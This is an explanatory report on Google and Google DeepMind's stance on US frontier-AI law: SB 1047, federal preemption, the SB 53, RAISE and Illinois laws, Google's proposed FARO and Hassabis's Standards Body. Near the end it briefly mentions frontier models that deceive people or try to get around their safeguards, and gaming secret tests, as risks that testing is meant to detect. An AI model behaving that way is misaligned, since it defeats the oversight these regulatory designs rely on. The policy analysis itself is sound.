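# Google and Google DeepMind on US AI legislation: SB 1047, federal preemption and frontier AI rules

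## What was SB 1047, and why did Google oppose it?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models and made them liable for breaking those duties. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. It passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Google opposed it, as did OpenAI and Meta.

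The bill targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws and proposals define these models differently. A common measure is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating point operations (FLOPs), and the threshold is often 10^26 FLOPs, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Lawmakers worry about these models because they are so general. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which handles AI bills in California's lower house, wrote that one of them "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic."

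Google develops its Gemini frontier models at Google DeepMind, a laboratory it created in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The laboratory is part of Google but has its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who speaks publicly about how governments should handle advanced AI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, speaks for the company on law and policy. Google opposed SB 1047 as a company, so its opposition is weak evidence of what Hassabis or his researchers thought of the bill.

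California was writing these rules mainly because Congress had not. The leading developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House and at international summits to test their models, but no law enforced those promises. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman who opposed the bill, that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, except the TikTok ban. California had already stepped in on data privacy and net neutrality. There was also a worry that existing federal policy rested on an executive order by President Biden, which the Republican platform of that summer promised to repeal.

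### How the bill worked

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor defined a "covered model" as one whose training took both more than 10^26 operations and computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning someone else's (adjusting a trained model with additional data), if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have updated the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

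Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
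- other grave harms of comparable severity

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training and switching off every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it had followed the protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy.

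Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

"Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, and the bill gave courts four things to weigh in applying it: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated its risks. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. On their reading, SB 1047 mostly clarified this existing duty. It also added paperwork and checks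 before anyone got hurt.

The bill required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would largely check whether the company followed its own published safety procedures, rather than whether the model was safe. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its controls, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

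Under SB 1047, a developer could not stop employees or contractors from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a breach, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the developer had broken no law. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

The attorney general could sue over violations, but developers faced fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the caps would be about $10 million and $30 million, which Google could easily absorb. Damages, including punitive damages, had no set limit.

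Google would also have had duties under the bill because it rents out computing power through Google Cloud. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's resources.

### What the August amendments removed

This bill was milder than the one the industry had fought for most of the year, because Wiener amended it heavily on 15 August 2024. The clearest account of the changes is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin was a partisan, but his account matches the final text on the main points. The table combines his list of changes with the description of the June version by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

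| | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a board of nine |
| False filings | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Fines | Share of development cost, excluding labor | Share of computing cost, and only after harm or imminent risk |
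| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a $10 million floor |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The largest cut was the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors, charged fees and advised the attorney general on violations. Its main remaining duties, updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and setting rules for auditors, went to the Government Operations Agency.

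Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. It now required audits two years sooner, and it required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the state. Overall, though, the changes moved the bill toward what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had asked for, which was to remove the Division and reduce enforcement before any harm occurred.

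### Google's own case

Google's letter to lawmakers predates those amendments. Its full text is hard to find, and the public record contains little more than one phrase, quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment."

That is a prediction about competitiveness, and it doesn't identify which provision would do the damage. It is weak as a claim about where companies would build AI because, as Wiener explained in his letter to Lofgren, the duties attached to doing business in California, wherever the developer was located. A company that moved its laboratory to Texas would still have had those duties unless it also stopped serving Californians. The prediction is more plausible as a claim about deployment, since a developer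 might delay or withhold a release in the state, though it would then forgo customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener also noted that people had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law that never happened. This is suggestive at best, because a privacy law and a liability regime for frontier models impose rather different burdens.

Google said much less about the whistleblower provisions. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had barely mentioned them in otherwise lengthy letters, and Google declined to comment when asked. The provisions were expanded in June, shortly after more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly called for stronger protection. Google's refusal to comment is weak evidence of its views on the provisions, but it does mean that the company's known opposition doesn't extend to every part of the bill.

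The amendments apparently didn't change Google's mind. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, lists Google with OpenAI and Meta among the bill's opponents, while Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill and Anthropic eventually supported it too.

### The trade groups' case

The most accessible detailed arguments against the bill came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce led the main coalition, whose signatories in September included the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet. Google belonged to TechNet, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). Anthropic did too, but it ended up on the other side. The coalition's letter lists associations, not their member companies, so these arguments are best treated as the associations' own, even where Google may well have agreed.

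The central complaint was liability for other people's misuse. In its request for a veto, CalChamber (2024) compared the bill to holding an engine's designer automatically liable for any dangerous vehicle that someone later built around it. The final text did not make liability automatic. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and its definition of harm excluded any that the developer's model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin describes the amendment on this point as clarifying that a developer was not responsible if a bad actor could have built the dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help.

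But the complaint had some merit. Developers had to plan for what other people might do to their models, and the protocol had to explain in detail how testing dealt with later modifications. CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be "reasonable" if the developer could not entirely rule out a catastrophe. The bill set no numerical level of acceptable risk and instead listed four factors for a judge to consider. That gave developers little certainty in advance, although tort law gives them no more today.

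A related objection was that the bill had the wrong target. NetChoice (2024), another technology trade group, wrote in a joint letter that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse." The Chamber of Progress (2024) had made a similar argument in March against an early draft, which required a "positive safety determination" before training. That requirement was later removed, but the bill still deliberately regulated developers. Wiener argued that the developer is the one who can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and that the largest developers had already promised to do so. This was the central disagreement, and no amendment could have settled it, because someone who thinks the law should apply only when a person misuses a tool will reject any version of SB 1047.

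The associations also said that the bill would end the release of large open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and alter. They objected partly to the shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The final text didn't require that. It covered only models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer, and Wiener told Lofgren that the duty ended once a model left the developer's hands. The $10 million floor also protected people who fine-tune open models on ordinary budgets. The amendments didn't remove the original developer's legal exposure, however. A company that publishes its weights cannot take them back if a danger emerges later, so reasonable care would probably have required more before an open release than before a closed one. This was a real deterrent for the few companies able to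 spend $100 million on a model and then give it away.

Opponents also argued that AI safety is a federal matter. In March, CalChamber (2024) told senators that Washington was already addressing the issue. By August the coalition could cite draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and CalChamber's *Floor Alert* urged legislators to support a national approach. The guidance was voluntary, but SB 1047 would have required developers to consider it. The bill also stated that it did not apply where federal law preempted (overrode) it, so Congress could later have displaced it with a law on the same subject.

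The coalition weakened its own argument that states should stay out when CalChamber said in the September letter that it would support a California executive order, or even a bill the following year, modeled on the federal commitments.

Some of the remaining objections were inaccurate by September. CalChamber complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but a phishing campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably grave. It also quoted the bill as requiring cloud companies to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the final text said "train". The concern about cloud companies having to collect customers' data was reasonable, and the amendments did not remove those duties.

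The associations' strongest objection was to the size threshold. They argued that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger, so the bill would burden large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. Although the state would have updated the threshold for computing operations every year, regulators could not lower the $100 million cost threshold. A dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted again.

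### The employees' letter and the veto

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued a statement supporting it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google Brain. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks.

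Axios doesn't break down the signatories by employer, so the statement shows that some current or former Google DeepMind staff disagreed with Google's position, but not how many. The signatories were also a small, self-selected group. Their view on feasibility still deserves some weight, because people who work at these companies are well placed to know whether such testing can be done.

Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, for reasons that only partly matched the industry's. Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

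The first of these is the trade groups' best argument. But Newsom sided with Wiener on the federal question. He rejected the idea that California had no role, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors. He only faintly echoed Google's warning about California's standing. In the message, he praised the state's AI industry and mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but did not predict that companies would leave.

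Newsom's objection about small models suggests a broader law, while his objection about basic functions suggests a narrower one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A law could address both objections by regulating models according to what they can do and where people use them, regardless of size. But that would have been a different bill, and Wiener said the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to change SB 1047. Newsom convened an expert working group on frontier models that same month, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

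## What has Google asked Washington to do about state AI laws?

In March 2025, less than six months after the SB 1047 veto, Google asked the White House to back a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. No state had yet enacted a safety law for these models. California, New York and Illinois have since done so, and in June 2026 Google wrote that it had supported such state legislation.

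### How federal preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so when Congress legislates on a subject within its powers, it can stop the states from regulating the same subject. This is called federal preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by barring states from passing certain laws in a statute. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for instance when a company could not obey both.

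Congress decides how much state law to override. Federal health privacy rules are a floor, so stricter state protections survive. Federal fuel economy law is closer to a ceiling, because states may not set their own standards. Congress can also block state action without creating a federal rule to replace it, as in 1998, when it barred new state taxes on internet access. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that Congress has faced this choice over new technologies many times in the past century.

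A president cannot override state laws by executive order. An order can direct federal agencies to sue a state, attach conditions to grants or use regulatory powers that Congress has already given them. Agency regulations can preempt state law, but only where a statute gives the agency that authority. Otherwise, a state law stays in force until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

A lot depends on whether Congress overrides state rules on building AI models or state rules on using them. A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is a rule on building, and it falls on the developer whatever customers later do with the model. A ban on biased hiring software is a rule on use, and applies whichever model the software runs on. Congress could take over the rules on building and leave states the rules on use, but the two overlap, because a state rule about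 what a chatbot may tell a child can force the developer to change the model itself.

### The 2025 submission

Google made its request in *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a 12-page document dated 13 March and submitted after the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Most of it concerns energy, export controls, copyright, patents and government purchasing, and one paragraph covers state AI laws.

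In that paragraph, Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and said preemption would allow a unified national framework focused on national security. Google was making a policy argument about who should regulate frontier models. The phrase is too strong as a description of current law, because Congress can regulate these models under its power over interstate commerce, but states can regulate them too until Congress preempts their laws.

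The scope of the request is also unclear. In the executive summary and in its blog post about the submission, Google referred to a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI *development*. Laws that "affect" frontier models are a much larger group. Gemini is both a frontier model and a consumer product, so a state law on chatbots, privacy or consumer fraud could affect it. Google may have wanted Congress to displace only bills like SB 1047, or also much ordinary state law, at least where that law touched the largest models.

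Google did not draft the national framework that would have replaced the state laws, but the rest of its submission gives a fair idea of what the company wanted.

| Subject | What Google proposed | Binding on a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST | No |
| Security and scaling of models | Federal guidelines and industry protocols | No |
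| Disclosure | Encouragement of model cards and technical reports | No |
| Misuse by customers or users | No responsibility for the developer | No, and it could narrow existing liability |
| Uses such as health care | Existing rules for each sector, with new ones only where "demonstrably necessary" | Only where a sector's rules already reach the developer |

The sectoral approach makes sense for applications. Google gave the example of autocorrect and an emergency-room tool, which carry very different risks, and a health regulator is better placed than a general AI agency to judge the second. But the approach does little about the dangers SB 1047 addressed. No sector regulator had the job of checking whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer had secured it against theft.

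On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it. Because developers often can't see how a customer uses a model, Google said they should give customers documentation but not be responsible for misuse. This is reasonable when a bank uses a model badly in its lending decisions. It is less convincing for catastrophic misuse, given Wiener's point that the developer can test a model before release. Google's rule would seem to make the developer responsible for that testing, yet Google proposed exempting developers from responsibility for misuse without any exception.

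Google asked the government to oppose some disclosure mandates, specifically those that would expose trade secrets, let competitors copy products or give adversaries a guide to getting around safeguards. It also said that model cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and limits, were already an industry norm.

Google's most developed proposal was for "home government" testing. The developer of a model with capabilities critical to national security would work with its own government on narrow, scientifically rigorous assessments. Other countries would accept the results and let the model into their markets without testing it again, which Google summed up as "test once, run everywhere". Government testers would have had expertise and, in areas such as nuclear weapons, knowledge that no company has. Google described the American evaluations as voluntary, so an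 optional assessment in the US could have replaced a compulsory one abroad. It did not propose that a bad result should stop a release.

The submission clearly asked for preemption but was vague about the federal standard, and it named no new duty for frontier developers. Google did leave room for governments to impose legal obligations on "high-risk" systems, and a national framework might have included some.

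### From the moratorium to the White House framework

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The moratorium went further than the narrow reading of Google's request, since it covered uses of AI as well as the development of frontier models, and it came with no national framework. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the moratorium. This report is evidence that Google wanted it, but weaker evidence of Google's terms than a document the company signed. It doesn't show, for example, whether Google would have preferred a shorter pause or one limited to frontier models.

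Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for a national approach to AI regulation in a *Fox News Sunday* interview reported on 1 December 2025. He pointed to the more than a thousand AI bills in state legislatures and asked how American companies could compete with China under so many different rules. He accepted that there should be some regulation. The interview is his clearest personal statement of Google's position, though he spoke in general terms. The number of bills also overstates the burden, because most never pass and many of those that do have nothing to do with frontier models.

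President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later in December. He could not preempt those laws himself, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a legislative proposal to Congress. There is little sign that Google publicly endorsed the order. Pichai's interview does not count as an endorsement, because he had asked for national rules, which the order could not supply.

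The White House released its legislative proposal, a four-page framework, in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. It preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards to a new federal regulator. The framework would have let states keep their general laws on matters such as child protection and fraud.

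This is close to what Google had requested a year earlier, but the similarity is weak evidence that Google influenced it. TechTarget reported that the White House received more than 8,700 submissions on the Action Plan, and Google was not the only large developer asking for relief from state laws. Opposition was also broad, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had told Congress that they would resist blanket preemption.

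### Google's record on the later state laws

While the federal debate continued, California passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

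In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislative staff called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". They noted that, to meet opponents' concerns, Wiener had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also addresses several of the objections in Google's 2025 submission. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or national security if disclosed. They can meet the reporting duty through a model card. The law doesn't create a new liability for what customers do with a model. The main grounds left for Google to object were that the duties were binding and that a state had imposed them.

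Google's public position on the bill is nonetheless hard to find. The committee listed Anthropic as a supporter, the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. It cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions to reflect the latest changes. When Newsom signed the bill, KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* included approving statements from Anthropic and from Meta, which had fought SB 1047, but none from Google.

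Google appears to have made no prominent statement for or against New York's RAISE Act, which was enacted in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the same model but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party to check whether the company complies with its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 2028 start for the audits.

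OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Google did not immediately reply to a request for comment when the House passed it on 27 May, according to an NBC News report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, which is little evidence of its views. But groups connected to Google objected to the bill. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google as a partner, asked lawmakers that same day to reject it. TechNet objected to the audits in committee.

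In its June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. It did not name a state, bill or date, or say what form the support took.

The description fits all three laws, so the claim could refer to any of them or to a bill elsewhere. It could well be true, because companies often tell a legislator's office privately that they can accept a bill, and reporters never hear of it. But no public endorsement by Google of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 comparable to Anthropic's has come to light, and the trade groups' record is evidence against the claim. Trade groups don't always reflect their members' views, though. Anthropic, which belonged to TechNet in 2024, publicly endorsed SB 53 the next year although TechNet opposed it.

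A company can consistently support a state law while wanting a federal one. Anthropic's head of policy praised SB 53 and in the same statement called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Google's position is in tension because of the request in its 2025 submission. If Congress had granted it promptly, it would have blocked the kind of state law that Google later said it had supported.

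OpenAI changed its position in a similar way, but more openly. It had also sought relief from state laws in 2025, but its *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the basis for a national law. OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them.

### Would one national rule be better?

The usual argument for preemption is that complying with different state laws is costly. A developer releases essentially the same model across the country, so conflicting requirements could force it to file duplicate paperwork or apply one state's rule to the whole product. Even similar laws can set different deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

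State frontier safety laws, though, have been fairly consistent so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from another law firm, Crowell & Moring, goes further and calls them "essentially a national framework". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

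Neither Google nor the trade groups seem to have published an estimate of what these laws cost a frontier developer. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected to the audit duty on feasibility, calling it an "impossible compliance burden" and arguing that there are no recognized standards or certified auditors for this work. Supporters expected the large accounting firms and specialist AI evaluators to do the audits, and lawmakers delayed the duty to give them time.

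The added cost is probably small for Google. The company acknowledged in its white paper that most frontier developers already publish safety frameworks. The main duties fall only on companies with revenues above $500 million, and Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in more than $350 billion a year. One framework can probably serve several states with modest changes. Audits will cost more, but a single audit should cover much of what a second state might demand. The compliance argument is much stronger for a small company facing dozens of different laws on hiring software or privacy. Google made that argument about privacy in its 2025 submission and asked for a national approach to privacy, but differences between state privacy laws are not a reason to override state laws on frontier safety.

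A better version of the complaint is that the strictest state ends up setting the rule for everyone, including people in other states who have no vote there. Illinois has under 4% of the US population, and *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that its legislators hoped to take the "de facto" national standard a step further. California and Illinois evidently also favor a single rulemaker within their borders, since both laws stop cities and counties from regulating in this area.

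Google also argued in the white paper that the federal government should lead where national security is at stake, because it has unique capabilities and access to intelligence. This is a good reason for Washington to run or supervise tests of whether a model gives real help to a weapons program, since judging that may require classified knowledge that a state emergency office doesn't have. But a state doesn't need secret intelligence to make a company publish its safety plan, report an accident or leave a whistleblower alone, so the argument doesn't justify preventing states from imposing those requirements.

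The main argument against preemption is that overriding state law without a federal standard, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, leaves nothing binding in its place. States also say they are acting because Congress won't. Pritzker, quoted in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling".

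The evidence of the past two years suggests that state laws increase the pressure on Congress to act, though defenders of preemption could argue that they reduce it. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, told WIRED that laws like his make federal legislation more likely, and OpenAI now offers the state laws to Congress as a starting point. State laws also give Congress something to bargain with, because relief from them is the main thing developers want from a federal bill. If Congress grants that relief first, developers will have much less reason to accept federal duties later.

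Most of this criticism would not apply if preemption took effect at the same time as federal duties at least as strong as those in SB 53. Even then, states would lose the ability to respond to new dangers before Congress did.

Google has softened its language on preemption. In the frontier section of the white paper, it wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction", but it did not repeat its call for preemption. It is unclear whether a lead jurisdiction would leave room for state laws. Kent Walker discussed the plan in July with Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, on Frazier and Walker's *Scaling Laws* (2026). He talked about standards, testing and federal supervision, but did not mention what should happen to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

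## What federal rules for frontier AI does Google now propose?

Google wants a private regulator for frontier AI, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Its June 2026 white paper, which also softened Google's language on state laws, proposes the body and calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. In July, Hassabis proposed a similar body that would test models itself and could eventually keep a model off the American market. Neither body appears to have been set up. A bill before Congress would give much of the same work to a government official and licensed private inspectors.

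### How the FARO would work

A self-regulatory organization is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

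Google listed several other models that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", including state bar associations, the American Medical Association and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid. The medical association is a poor example, since doctors can practice without joining it. The grid body is more instructive. It relied on voluntary standards for decades, until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people.

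Google argues for a private body mostly on the grounds of staffing and speed. A FARO could pay market salaries, which government agencies struggle to do, and its employees could hold security clearances. It could also revise its standards faster than an ordinary agency.

The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives. Google did not specify the ratio or say who would choose the independent directors. It named the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Energy as possible supervisors. The choice would matter because Commerce already houses the government's AI testing center and Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, while Treasury mostly deals with finance.

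A company would become a member of the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. Google accepted 10^26 FLOPs as a temporary threshold, although it agrees with the trade groups that training compute is a poor measure of danger. The FARO or NIST would promptly replace the threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone would then have to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, but a developer outside the FARO would have no obvious duty to do so.

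Each member would publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would include risk thresholds with matching safeguards, measures to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and a plan for incidents. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google did not propose a penalty for a false attestation.

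### What the auditors would check

An outside auditor would review each developer once a year. At first the audit would be procedural, like the one in SB 1047, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Google expects established audit firms to be able to do this work, which undercuts NetChoice's objection to the Illinois audits.

Google attached three protections for the companies:

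- Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards.
- Companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report.
- The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

The document rule worries me mainly because an auditor who sees only standard documents will have trouble discovering what the company left out of them.

 Corrections before the final report are normal in auditing, though here they could mean that the report never records the original failure.

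Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits, which would examine the models as well as the paperwork. Google gave no date for this change.

It is hard to tell how much of the plan would be binding. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, wrote that the new body could "verify independent, voluntary audits". But FINRA and the grid body enforce compulsory rules, and Google wrote in the paper about empowering the FARO to enforce safety measures. The audits may be voluntary only until the FARO has its own standards, although Walker did not say so. A private body cannot compel a company that declines to join, so a binding FARO would need an act of Congress, for which Google did not offer a draft.

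The paper also leaves preemption open. Google did not explicitly ask for it, but it wanted a "unified framework" covering safety, security, incident reporting and transparency. The framework would hardly be unified if every state kept its own rules on incident reporting and transparency.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body, also modeled on FINRA, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He signed it as head of Google DeepMind but published it on his own newsletter site. He didn't mention the FARO or state laws. His argument was more urgent than Google's. He expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, within a few years, and thinks a commercial and geopolitical race is pushing developers to build the technology faster than they can understand it.

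The Standards Body would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

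The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and would check for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the Standards Body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer.

Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Google's white paper proposes nothing like this. Federal supervision could matter a good deal, because competitors who privately agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

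The essay leaves some large gaps. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could share a model the day before release and still comply. Hassabis did not define what counts as passing the test, and it is unclear whether a model with dangerous knowledge but strong safeguards would pass. The test is required for deployment on the US market, so a laboratory could apparently keep using a model that failed internally, even to help build its successor, although Hassabis names self-improving systems as one of the coming dangers.

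### One model under each plan

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model can guide a trained biologist through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Its safeguards block nearly every such request but fail against one persistent line of questioning that the developer has not found.

In the FARO's first stage, a developer would apply its own framework, decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and attest that it had followed its procedures. It would give the government early access and then release the model. If an auditor found months later that staff had skipped a round of testing required by the framework, the developer would run the tests and the FARO would receive a confidential report. The only clear obstacle to release would have been the developer's own judgment. Google wrote that the FARO could verify safety practices before a launch, which might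 imply a power to object, but it did not explain what would happen after a failed check.

In the later stage, the FARO has a standard for biological safeguards, and an independent auditor finds the weakness, so the developer fails a substantive test. Failing would stop the release if the audit came first and the FARO's rules required the developer to pass it before releasing the model. Google specified neither the timing nor the requirement, so the audit could also come after the release and lead only to repairs.

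Under Hassabis's plan, the Standards Body might find the same weakness with a secret test. During the voluntary period, the developer could fix the weakness, delay the release or release the model anyway. Once the test became compulsory, a model that failed would be kept out of the US market until the developer fixed the weakness and the model passed.

### The two bills in Congress

Three weeks before Google published its paper, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year by government-licensed verifiers. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically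 regulating the development of" AI models of any size. The framework and audit requirements would have expired after three years too.

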